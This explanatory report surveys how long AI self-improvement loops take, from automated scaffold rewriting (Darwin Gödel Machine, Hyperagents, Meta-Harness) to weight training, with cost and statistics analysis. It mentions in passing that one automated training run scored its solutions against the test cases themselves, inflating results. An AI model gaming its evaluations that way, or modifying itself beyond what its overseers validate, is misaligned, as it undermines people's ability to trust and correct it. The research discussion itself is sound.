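# How long each loop of AI self-improvement takes, from scaffold changes to new pretraining runs

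## What a self-improvement loop is and what its cycle time measures

AI developers now use AI systems to build AI systems. A language model writes training code, runs experiments and sorts through the results, and the improved model that results helps with the next round. A self-improvement loop is any process in which a better AI system helps to make the next one. A large AI laboratory runs several of these loops at once, and they take very different amounts of time. An engineer can rewrite a model's instructions and try the new version the same afternoon, while training a new model from scratch takes months. Gains compound only when a loop repeats, so the time each loop takes directly affects how fast AI could accelerate its own development.

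### The parts of an AI system

A language model is a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, to reduce the model's errors. The weights then normally stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is a checkpoint.

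The first and usually longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but does not yet follow instructions reliably. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring by checking the answer or running the code.

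A model on its own takes in text or images and gives back an answer. To work for hours on a piece of software, it needs a scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which consists of the prompts that instruct it, the tools it can use, a memory, and the control code that decides what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a pair, $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. An improvement can change either one and leave the other alone. According to the paper, scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes use far more computation and have more lasting effects across everything the model does. A scaffold is made of text and code, so an engineer or the agent itself can edit a file, try the result and restore the old version if the change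 doesn't help. Changing the weights requires collecting data, occupying many chips, and then checking that nothing else has got worse.

Weights can also change without a separate training phase. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the name test-time training for methods that update the weights while the model is in use, in response to the current question or session. On a longer timescale, a developer can continue training an existing model on more data instead of starting over, which brings the total to five loops.

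| Loop | What one turn changes | What it builds on | Order of magnitude of one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold improvement | Prompts, tools, memory, control code | A model with fixed weights | Hours |
| Live weight updates | Some or all of the weights, during use | A model already at work | Seconds to hours |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights, through scored rollouts | A base model or a later checkpoint | Weeks |
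| Continued training | Weights, through further data | An existing model | Weeks |
| Full pretraining | All the weights, and often the network's design and data | A random starting point | Months |

These times are rough and exclude testing and a cautious release, which can lengthen any of them. This report calls loops that take hours to weeks fast and loops that take months slow.

### What makes it a loop

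The defining feature of a self-improvement loop, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on risks to civilisation, is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A reinforcement-learning run that only improves a model's answers to medical questions produces a better model but does not form such a loop, because it does not make the next run any faster. The process can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and machines together, and does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. According to the paper, a growing share of AI labour does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of this kind.

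A self-improvement loop is easy to confuse with the loop an agent runs within a task, in which it repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step. *HELIX* (2026), which describes a method for improving model and scaffold together, separates this fast interaction loop from a slower loop across rounds, which uses evidence from many tasks to produce a new version of the model and its scaffolds. Only the slower loop is a self-improvement loop, though the evidence it uses comes from the interaction loop.

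People are usually still part of the self-improvement loop. Chen and colleagues sort the research by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, an automatic signal with a person auditing the outcomes, or nobody outside the system. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed belong to the second group, though the survey covers only published work, and the most advanced private work may look different. The best-documented industrial case, at Anthropic, fits the pattern. The company's essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, while people were still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. In one experiment, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the performance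 of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed roughly 23% in about a week. But people had picked the question and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

A self-improvement loop can be strong even with people in it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) introduces operational closure, the share of a potential gain, from 0 to 1, that survives evaluation and integration and reaches the successor system. A laboratory where people efficiently check and adopt AI-written improvements can score higher on this measure than a fully automatic workflow whose output mostly fails the tests. Human review adds time, though, and the hours a result spends waiting for review count toward the length of the loop, just as training hours do.

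### Conflicting senses of "recursive self-improvement"

The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement, but the term has several senses, and depending on the sense, it began years ago or has not begun. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, distinguish the main ones in an informal note. All involve some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some writers apply the term to any such feedback, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI systems carry out the whole process autonomously. Anthropic uses the last sense, and says of it "We are not there yet". *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), by contrast, applies the term to a loop that repeatedly post-trains and retests a model. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) records that Jack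 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, an AI that designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' own work.

The METR researchers avoid the term for technical purposes and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition exactly. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency (the less computation a given level of capability requires, the higher $A$), $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capabilities of the resulting models. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by one per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if

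$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product represents the loop itself, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find better algorithms faster. In a calibration they call back-of-the-envelope, Cunningham and colleagues find that for this feedback to be strong enough, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is around 9%, though rising. The feedback therefore looks too weak for now, but the data are thin.

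In the model, better algorithms raise capabilities at once. A laboratory may first have to spend months training a new AI model, and the condition does not include that delay.

### Four quantities

Cycle time is the calendar time from the start of work on an improvement until the improved system is helping with the next one. It does not measure the total amount of computation. It includes developing the idea, any small trial before the full training run, the run itself, testing, and internal deployment, when the laboratory puts the new system to work. Internal deployment can come well before a public release. Burtsev's model represents cycle time as an end-to-end delay, which he sets at half a year in his main scenarios. He chose that figure as plausible and did not measure it.

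Cadence is the interval between one improved system and the next, and it can be much shorter than the cycle time if cycles overlap. Suppose a laboratory takes nine months to build each model and starts a new one every three months. From month nine on, it finishes a model every three months. But the first project that the month-nine model can help from the start is the one that begins that month and ends in month eighteen. The two models finished in between are already under way by month nine, so it can help only with their later stages. Someone who estimated the cycle time from release dates would therefore get three months instead of nine.

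The gain per cycle is how much better the system is after one turn of the loop. Chen and colleagues point out that "better" always depends on some evaluator, such as a test suite or another model acting as judge. For a self-improvement loop, the gain that matters is in the ability to do AI research, which a higher score on the loop's own tests may or may not reflect.

A loop's ceiling is the best performance it can reach while everything outside it stays fixed. For the scaffold loop, that means the best that any prompts, tools and control code can achieve with a given set of weights. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that can change both scaffold and weights, calls this the "harness-only ceiling" and examines whether weight updates can exceed it. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) illustrates how the two kinds of change can add up. After a joint run that evolved a model's prompts and trained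 its weights, the system solved 21.2% of a hard set of problems at the first attempt. The trained weights with the original prompt solved 11.6%, and the evolved prompt with the original weights solved 10.6%. Those lower figures are not strictly ceilings, because the prompt and weights were tuned together in one run. On a set of mathematics problems, almost all of the gain came from the weights.

It is also hard to tell when a loop has reached its ceiling. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* notes that a plateau may mean that the capability is exhausted or only that the measurement no longer registers progress. A new network design or training method may also raise the ceiling for every loop that builds on it.

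An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities can offset each other. Suppose a system starts at 100 points on some measure of research ability. The scaffold loop takes one week per turn, and each turn closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 130. The training loop takes ten weeks per turn and adds 20 points each time, with a ceiling too high to matter within the year. The scaffold loop alone brings the system to 115 after one week, 122.5 after two, and within a tenth of a point of 130 by week ten. The training loop alone reaches only 120 by week ten, but it overtakes the scaffold loop at week 20, when it reaches 140. After 50 weeks, the scaffold loop has added 30 points in 50 turns, while the training loop has added 100 in five. Doubling the speed of the scaffold loop would add practically nothing to the year's total, but shortening the training loop from ten weeks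 to eight would allow a sixth turn and add another 20 points.

The example treats the loops as separate, but real ones interact. Each new model may create room for further scaffold improvements. If the scaffold ceiling always lies 30 points above what the current model reaches unaided, the combined system reaches about 230 soon after the fifth training turn. That is better than either loop alone, but the system still gains only 20 points every ten weeks, the pace of the slower training loop. A better scaffold may also shorten the training loop by letting agents write the training code and analyse the trial results sooner. How much shorter it gets depends on how much of the ten weeks is work that agents can speed up, rather than fixed computing time.

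Whether this example applies to actual systems depends on two things its invented numbers assumed: that the fast loops level off, and that the length of a training run then limits the pace of improvement.

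## Improving the scaffold while the model stays fixed

The scaffold loop is fast because it involves no training. Most automated loops follow the same routine. A program picks an existing version of the agent and runs it on test tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software. A language model reads the records of the failed attempts, looks for a cause, and rewrites a prompt, a tool or some of the control code. The program then tests the new version, keeps or discards it depending on the result, and starts again.

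In the notation of Ren and colleagues, with the weights $\theta$ fixed, the routine looks for the scaffold

$$\Sigma^* = \arg\max_{\Sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r(x;\theta,\Sigma)\big],$$

where $x$ is a task of the kind the agent has to handle, $r$ is its score on that task, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's answers. Nobody can measure that average exactly. Each turn relies on an estimate from a limited number of runs, and a good estimate takes far longer to get than a new idea for the scaffold.

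### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead. They also kept many variants at once, as in Darwinian evolution.

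The system starts from a single agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The agent has only two tools: one runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Every later version that still works joins an archive. At each turn the system draws an agent from the archive at random, with a probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

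where $\alpha$ is the share of test tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of working versions already made directly from it. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. With four offspring its weight drops to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so the system will occasionally build on it too.

Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the agent failed, the agent's attempted fix, and the hidden tests that the fix failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer, and the agent carries out that request on its own code. One such change let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another made it try again whenever its fix was empty or changed only test files. This is a self-improvement loop and not just a search for a good program,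 because an agent that gets better at fixing software should also get better at rewriting its own code, which is itself a programming task.

Each new agent first attempted ten tasks, which tested whether it could still edit code. About half passed and attempted 50 more. Agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive then attempted another 140.

After 80 rewrites, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The benchmark consists of real issues from Python projects that people have checked for solvability. A hand-designed agent, the best open-source one whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. These 2025 results are useful for comparing variants of the method but of little use for judging what agents can do today.

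Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent did all the rewriting, so improvements in coding skill never led to better rewrites. Its gains came early and tapered off, and it reached 39.0%. Another version had no archive and always built on its latest working agent. It reached only 23.0%, because one bad rewrite made later improvements harder. The full system could recover from bad rewrites. The ancestors of its best agent include two that scored worse than the versions they came from. A version that kept the archive but always modified the top scorer reached 39.7%.

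So the system got 19 of its 30 points without better agents making the rewriting better. That feedback added the other 11, a sizeable contribution, but the archive mattered more.

The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The full run produced 80 new agents, or about one every 4.2 hours. The system worked on two agents at a time, so each loop took more than eight hours on average.

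### Later designs

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the step in which o1 reads the logs and proposes an improvement, which its designers wrote specifically for coding agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable by putting the agent that does the tasks and the agent that does the rewriting into one program that can modify both. This should matter most outside programming, where skill at the task does not make an agent good at rewriting code. The rules for scoring versions and for choosing which one to modify stayed fixed in the main experiments.

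To test whether the rewriting itself had improved, they evolved these agents on reviewing research papers and designing reward functions for robots. They then froze the rewriting part and applied it to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations it produced graders that matched expert human grades 63% of the time, while the original rewriting part produced graders that scored zero. This gap somewhat overstates the improvement, because the original grader scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from learning the format. When the rewriting part could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that started from scratch reached 61% and runs with the evolved agents reached 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved rewriting skill clearly led to faster early progress, but the experiment doesn't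 show that it leads to a better final agent.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong coding agent to design scaffolds for a different model. At each iteration, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, searches a folder that holds the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier scaffold. It then writes new scaffolds, each a complete Python program that can differ in how it handles prompts, memory and control flow. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. On three text-classification problems, such as predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, the best scaffold averaged 48.6% on questions held back from the search, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier hand-designed scaffold with the same model. The search did much worse without the full logs.

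Meta-Harness does not by itself form a self-improvement loop, since a better text classifier does not help Claude Code write the next scaffold. It could become part of one if it optimized the scaffold of the coding agent that runs its search.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) arranges the rewriting in levels and uses the same fixed model at each. At the bottom level, the model uses a scaffold to play text-based games. One level up, it rewrites that scaffold. Above that, it rewrites the strategy for rewriting, such as how to choose which version to start from and which ones to keep. The code that runs the top level is frozen, and the system cannot change how its versions are scored. On Crafter, a game about gathering resources and surviving, the model's progress rose from 11.6% to 44.6% with the top level and to 36.4% without it. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, ordinary scaffold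 rewriting produced most of the gain, and improving the rewriter added a smaller amount.

### Why testing takes most of the time

Rewriting can be very quick. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, one agent noted at 1:03 a.m. that its latest version had become far too lenient as a paper reviewer, and it recorded a corrected prompt less than three minutes later. Testing is much more expensive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, running an agent on 60 tasks cost about 350 dollars. If all 41 or so agents that passed the basic check ran those tasks, that cost about 14,000 of the 22,000 dollars, not counting the longer tests of the best agents. Lee and colleagues also call evaluation the main computational bottleneck in their searches.

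Testing is expensive because small gains are hard to tell from luck. Suppose the current agent succeeds half the time, and a rewrite raises its true success rate from 50% to 52%. Each run ends in success or failure, so a test of 60 runs will typically miss the true rate by six or seven points in one direction or the other. That is more than three times the gain. The usual standard is to accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of runs for each version is then

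$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. With $p_1=0.50$ and $p_2=0.52$, this comes to about 9,800 runs of each version.

| True gain over a 50% success rate | Runs of each version | Cost of each version at the Darwin Gödel Machine's 2025 price per run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 500 dollars |
| 10 points | 390 | 2,200 dollars |
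| 5 points | 1,600 | 9,100 dollars |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 57,000 dollars |

Checking one two-point improvement to this standard would thus have cost more than twice as much as the entire two-week experiment. A search needs less certainty, because it only has to pick the better version more often than not. With 1,250 runs of each version, it would pick correctly about 84% of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 60 or 200 runs per version, which could reliably reveal only large gains.

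The same arithmetic applies to published results. The full Darwin Gödel Machine scored 11 points higher than the version without self-improvement, which is a little over two standard errors if both scores come from 200 tasks. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also searched for a scaffold for Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and reached 76.4%, against 74.7% for a strong hand-built scaffold. That is a difference of one or two tasks, and they ran the search on the same 89 tasks.

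Testing many versions also makes the best score misleadingly high. Suppose 60 versions all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts 100 tasks. The highest score will be about 61% by chance, which looks like an 11-point gain even though nothing has improved. Measuring the final score on new tasks reveals the mistake, but by then time has already been lost building on the wrong version.

How long the test takes depends on how many runs can happen at once. If each run takes ten minutes, 9,800 runs take 68 days one after another, or about 16 hours with 100 running in parallel. With enough computers, the whole test could finish in little more than ten minutes, but it can't finish faster than a single run. If the tasks take an agent a full day, testing a new scaffold takes at least a day, however many computers are available. This limit matters for AI research, where the tasks of most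 interest are often long.

There are ways to choose between versions with less testing. Running both on the same tasks removes some of the noise, because some tasks are easy or hard for both. If the outcomes differ on only one task in ten, about 2,000 tasks are enough to detect the two-point gain. Zhou ranks versions by $\mu - 0.5\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the average score minus a penalty that grows with the spread $\sigma$ of the scores and shrinks with the number of trials $n$. A version that averages 0.50 over nine trials with a spread of 0.30 gets 0.45, so it ranks below a steadier one that averages 0.48 with a spread of 0.06. Zhou also reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, ran 2.4 to 6.9 times faster than its predecessor.

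Other researchers limit the number of test runs and accept the noise. *HERO* (2026) reran Meta-Harness for comparison, with three new scaffolds per iteration, and the search used up its budget of test runs after 4 to 11 iterations. *WHALE* (2026), which combines scaffold search with weight training, uses one attempt per example during the search. These limits keep the loop fast, but the search sometimes keeps a worse version or discards a better one.

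The trade-off gets harder as a search goes on. In Zhou's experiments, the first iteration usually brought the largest improvement, and later ones brought smaller gains. Each time the gain halves, the number of runs needed to detect it roughly quadruples. A scaffold loop whose iterations initially take a few hours will therefore either slow down or choose more changes by luck, even before it reaches any limit set by the fixed model.

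## Whether scaffold improvements run out

Zhou's shrinking gains could mean that the scaffold loop was nearing a limit set by the fixed model, or only that the search could no longer find the remaining improvements. In the second case, a better search could keep the loop going.

### The argument for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a short proof that repeated improvement must slow down whenever quality has a maximum. Let $V_0$ be the initial quality of an agent's work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\eta_t$ be the average gain in round $t$. If every round adds something, all the gains together cannot exceed the remaining room:

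$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le 1-V_0.$$

If every round improves the agent but its quality cannot exceed 1, the gains must shrink towards zero, because repeated gains of any fixed size would eventually pass that limit. An agent that starts at 0.4 has 0.6 left to gain, so at most 12 rounds can add 0.05 or more, and at most 60 can add 0.01 or more. If the agent can never get past some lower quality $B$, the same reasoning applies with $B$ in place of 1.

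The proof is sound, but it applies to any measure with a maximum score and doesn't show when gains will slow. For example, the share of tasks solved cannot exceed 100%, however capable the agent becomes. The proof doesn't apply to open-ended measures, such as the length of the tasks an agent can finish, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. Shrinking gains alone also don't prove that there is a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit.

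Applying the argument to frozen weights requires two further assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can expand what an agent can do without changing its weights. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check fixes it previously couldn't verify. The second is that the weights $W$ set a limit, $V^*(W)$, that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Together, these assumptions imply that a scaffold loop may speed up for a while as new tools make new work possible, but will level off at or below $V^*(W)$. Only new weights or a new network design can raise that limit.

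Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues do not prove either assumption. They verified the algebra with a proof checker, but the check does not show whether real agents behave this way.

If a system simply picks its agents' best answer, adding more agents helps it reach the best agent's ceiling sooner but not exceed it. A majority vote could do better than any single agent if the agents failed on different tasks. In a test with 30 agents built on two Claude models, a majority failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, including some that none of the 30 solved.

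The paper's evidence that gains shrink in practice is weak. Agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. In the three rounds after the first, the stronger model's average score rose by 0.156, then 0.068, then 0.029. But the program stopped working on a task once it passed, so each round had fewer and harder tasks left to improve, which would shrink the gains even without a ceiling. The scaffold also stayed the same throughout, so the test covers repeated revision of code, not of scaffolds.

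They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. The same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, though the decline was somewhat slower. People usually make large changes first and then polish, so a frozen model is not needed to explain the pattern.

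Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but did not run, an experiment that would settle whether richer scaffolds let a model solve more tasks or only help it solve the same tasks faster. Researchers would give one fixed model successively richer scaffolds: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, they would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries. That share would rise if richer scaffolds let the model solve more tasks and stay flat if they only made it faster.

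### What scaffold searches gain

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement so far. It tests four search methods, including Hyperagents, on two scaffolds and two benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 as the fixed model. The benchmarks are Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of 97 customer-service tasks in banking. This produced sixteen evolved agents, and each attempted every task eight times. The paper distinguishes reliability, the average success rate, from coverage, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in eight attempts.

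Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and coverage in ten. Changes in reliability ranged from -2.2 to +6.6 points, and changes in coverage from -3.4 to +11.3. All sixteen agents solved some tasks that the original never had and failed some that it had solved. One agent's reliability rose by 5.2 points while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

Some of this turnover is probably luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has about a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each made eight attempts, one would "cover" the task and the other wouldn't in about half of all comparisons. The changes in reliability are a better guide because they use every attempt.

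The gains also cost money. A search cost between about $720 and $2,400, and eight of the eleven agents with better reliability cost 2 to 27% more per attempt. The agent with the 27% increase improved by only 0.8 points. But an agent that costs more per attempt can still cost less per solved task if it needs fewer attempts. On the banking tasks, one evolved agent solved more tasks in four attempts than the original did in eight, at a lower total cost.

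For AI research, gains on new kinds of tasks matter most, and these were smaller. Reliability rose in ten of the sixteen cases on tasks that the search had not used but that came from the same benchmark. When the researchers moved the agents to a different benchmark in the same field, it rose in only seven, and the changes ranged from -2.3 to +3.1 points. Coverage fell for seven of the eight agents on the new service tasks but rose by up to 8 points for seven of the eight on the new programming tasks.

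These searches had probably not reached the limit of what the model could do. Each ran for 20 generations, and in half the cases the selected version came from generation 15 or later. After studying the runs, the researchers changed how the search diagnosed failures, chose versions and decided which to keep. With the same model, the new search beat the best of the four earlier methods in every setting, by 0.9 to 1.6 points of reliability. The redesign drew on runs from the same benchmarks, which may have helped it, but the result still shows that a better search can keep finding improvements after an existing one has stalled.

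### Rewriting the scaffold or trying again

A scaffold search makes many attempts at each task, so some of its apparent gain could come from the extra attempts. *Beneath the Surface* cites a study that tested this, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study gave scaffold search and plain repetition the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

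When models had no access to the tests that score the tasks, a single attempt succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. Making five attempts and choosing the one the model judged best raised the average to 72.3%. Scaffold search ended at 67.4%, slightly below a single attempt. With access to the tests, five attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks. The evolved scaffolds solved 69.7% at the first attempt, and 79.0% if any of five attempts counted. Most of the gain from scaffold search therefore came from repeated attempts, which are simpler to make without the search.

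They also evolved scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to choose a version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after.

This is a fair warning about published gains, but it does not prove that scaffold search is useless. The search was small, with five rounds and one attempt per task, and 34 tasks are too few to detect a gain of two or three points, which is what *Beneath the Surface* typically found on a similar benchmark. The comparison also leaves out that a better scaffold can be reused after the search ends, while making five attempts takes five times as much compute on every future task. That makes scaffold changes more useful for a self-improvement loop, provided they also help on new tasks.

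Scaffold changes helped much more in long, unfamiliar games. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules and the goal itself. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and instructions for itself. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. One tool listed what had changed between two screens. In one game, self-written tools raised Terra's score from 11.8 to 100, and no Terra configuration without them came close to 100.

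This supports the assumption that new tools can let a model do new tasks while its weights stay fixed. The agents started from a well-designed scaffold, so they were not just adding missing standard features. But each scaffold was for one game, and the experiment did not test whether it would help in another.

Whether scaffold changes help also seems to depend on the model. Zhou's system made no progress on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, with a smaller DeepSeek model, which Zhou attributes to the model's limits and the lack of useful feedback. In a different NetHack test by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, scaffold changes raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 44.3 to 61.3, while GPT-5.4's score fell from 50.4 to 49.0. The two tests use different scores and rules, so their results are not directly comparable.

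### What training adds once the scaffold stalls

If scaffold search stops finding improvements, the natural next step is to train the weights. *SIA* automates this. A Claude model rewrites the scaffold around a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, until progress stalls. The Claude model then chooses a reinforcement-learning method and trains a small set of added weights on the same task.

| Task | Initial scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | After weight training |
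|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting criminal charges in Chinese cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speed of a program for protein-structure prediction (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (quality from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The scaffold produced most of the gain in two of the three tasks and almost none in the third, writing fast code for a particular chip. That task depends on detailed knowledge of the hardware, and training cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds.

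The results do not show that scaffold changes had reached their limit. In the gene-activity task, much of the extra gain came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values. Any scaffold could have contained those lines, but the search never tried them. No experiment continued the scaffold search with as much computation as the training used. In the legal task, training ran the model's solutions against the test cases themselves, so 70.1% probably overstates how well the model would do on new cases.

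The legal task also shows how hard it is to say what limit the weights impose. The scaffold search built a conventional text classifier, a separate program that learns from labelled cases, so the system gained new knowledge while the language model's weights stayed fixed. If a scaffold can train other programs, how far the system can improve also depends on the data and computation available to the scaffold.

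Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, looked more closely at which failures scaffold changes can fix. Their agents had to plan trips lasting several days, and an automatic check scored the plans. Some failures came from the process: the agent repeated the same action or ran out of steps before it delivered a plan. Others came from the content, when the agent delivered a plan but a poor one. Since an undelivered plan scores zero, the average score is

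$$S = r\,\bar{q},$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that deliver a plan and $\bar{q}$ is the average quality of the delivered plans. A scaffold that only helps the agent finish can raise $r$ to 1 at most, and the score then cannot exceed $\bar{q}$.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, scaffold search raised the delivery rate from 59% to 88% and the score from 0.156 to 0.292. The share of attempts that failed by looping or running out of steps fell from 64% to 37%, but the share that failed because of a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, as many attempts that would have stalled now produced bad plans. On tasks where the model could already deliver a plan without the evolved scaffold, the scaffold raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.02.

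But the search may have stalled partly because the reports that guided it gave detailed figures on the process but didn't break down why the plans lost points. Tian and colleagues name this as one reason, and better feedback might have let the search go further. Across eight models, scaffold search raised scores by 0.05 to 0.14 for five and made no difference for the other three.

### Whether gains carry over to the next model

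A new model could gain more from an old scaffold than the previous model did, do just as well with a plain scaffold, or do better with the plain one. *DarwinX* (August 2026), which describes another scaffold search, notes that its experiments did not measure how much of a scaffold survives a change of model. If little survives, laboratories may have to repeat the search at every model release.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, have since run scaffold searches on a sequence of four Gemini models. For each model, they ran one search from a plain scaffold. They also ran a continued search, which carried over the previous model's scaffold and a record of earlier changes, the reasons for them and their results. The table gives the success rates on about 45 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that the searches had not used.

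| Model | Plain scaffold | New search | Continued search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

A new search added between 1.7 and 5.9 points for every model, so scaffolds could still be improved after each upgrade. The share of failures it removed grew from about 4% for the oldest model to 57% for the newest. However, the 57% figure is based on fewer than three tasks, and each search ran only once.

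Starting from earlier work beat a new search by 3.5 and 1.6 points with two of the three later models, but trailed it by 0.8 points with the newest. This comparison does not separate the effect of the inherited scaffold from that of the record of past changes. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues separated the two and found the record more useful. They evolved scaffolds for Claude Opus 5.5 and then used them with Gemini 3.8 Flash in four fields. In all four, Gemini initially did worse than with a plain scaffold, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. After ten more rounds of search, the inherited scaffolds still trailed a fresh start in three fields. When the search could also read the record, its scaffolds scored highest in all four. On office tasks, the search reached 84.8 points with the record and 73.4 without it, from the same starting scaffold.

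Other transfers worked without any further search. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold that raised a weaker Qwen model from 29.2% to 78.0% also raised the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini gained fewer points but had less room to improve, and the scaffold removed more than half of its failures. In *TTHE* (2026), scaffolds evolved with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5 from 36% to 68% on the same set of database questions. These scaffolds probably transferred because they were closely fitted to the tasks, and information about a task can help any model. A scaffold that corrects one model's habits may hinder a model with different ones.

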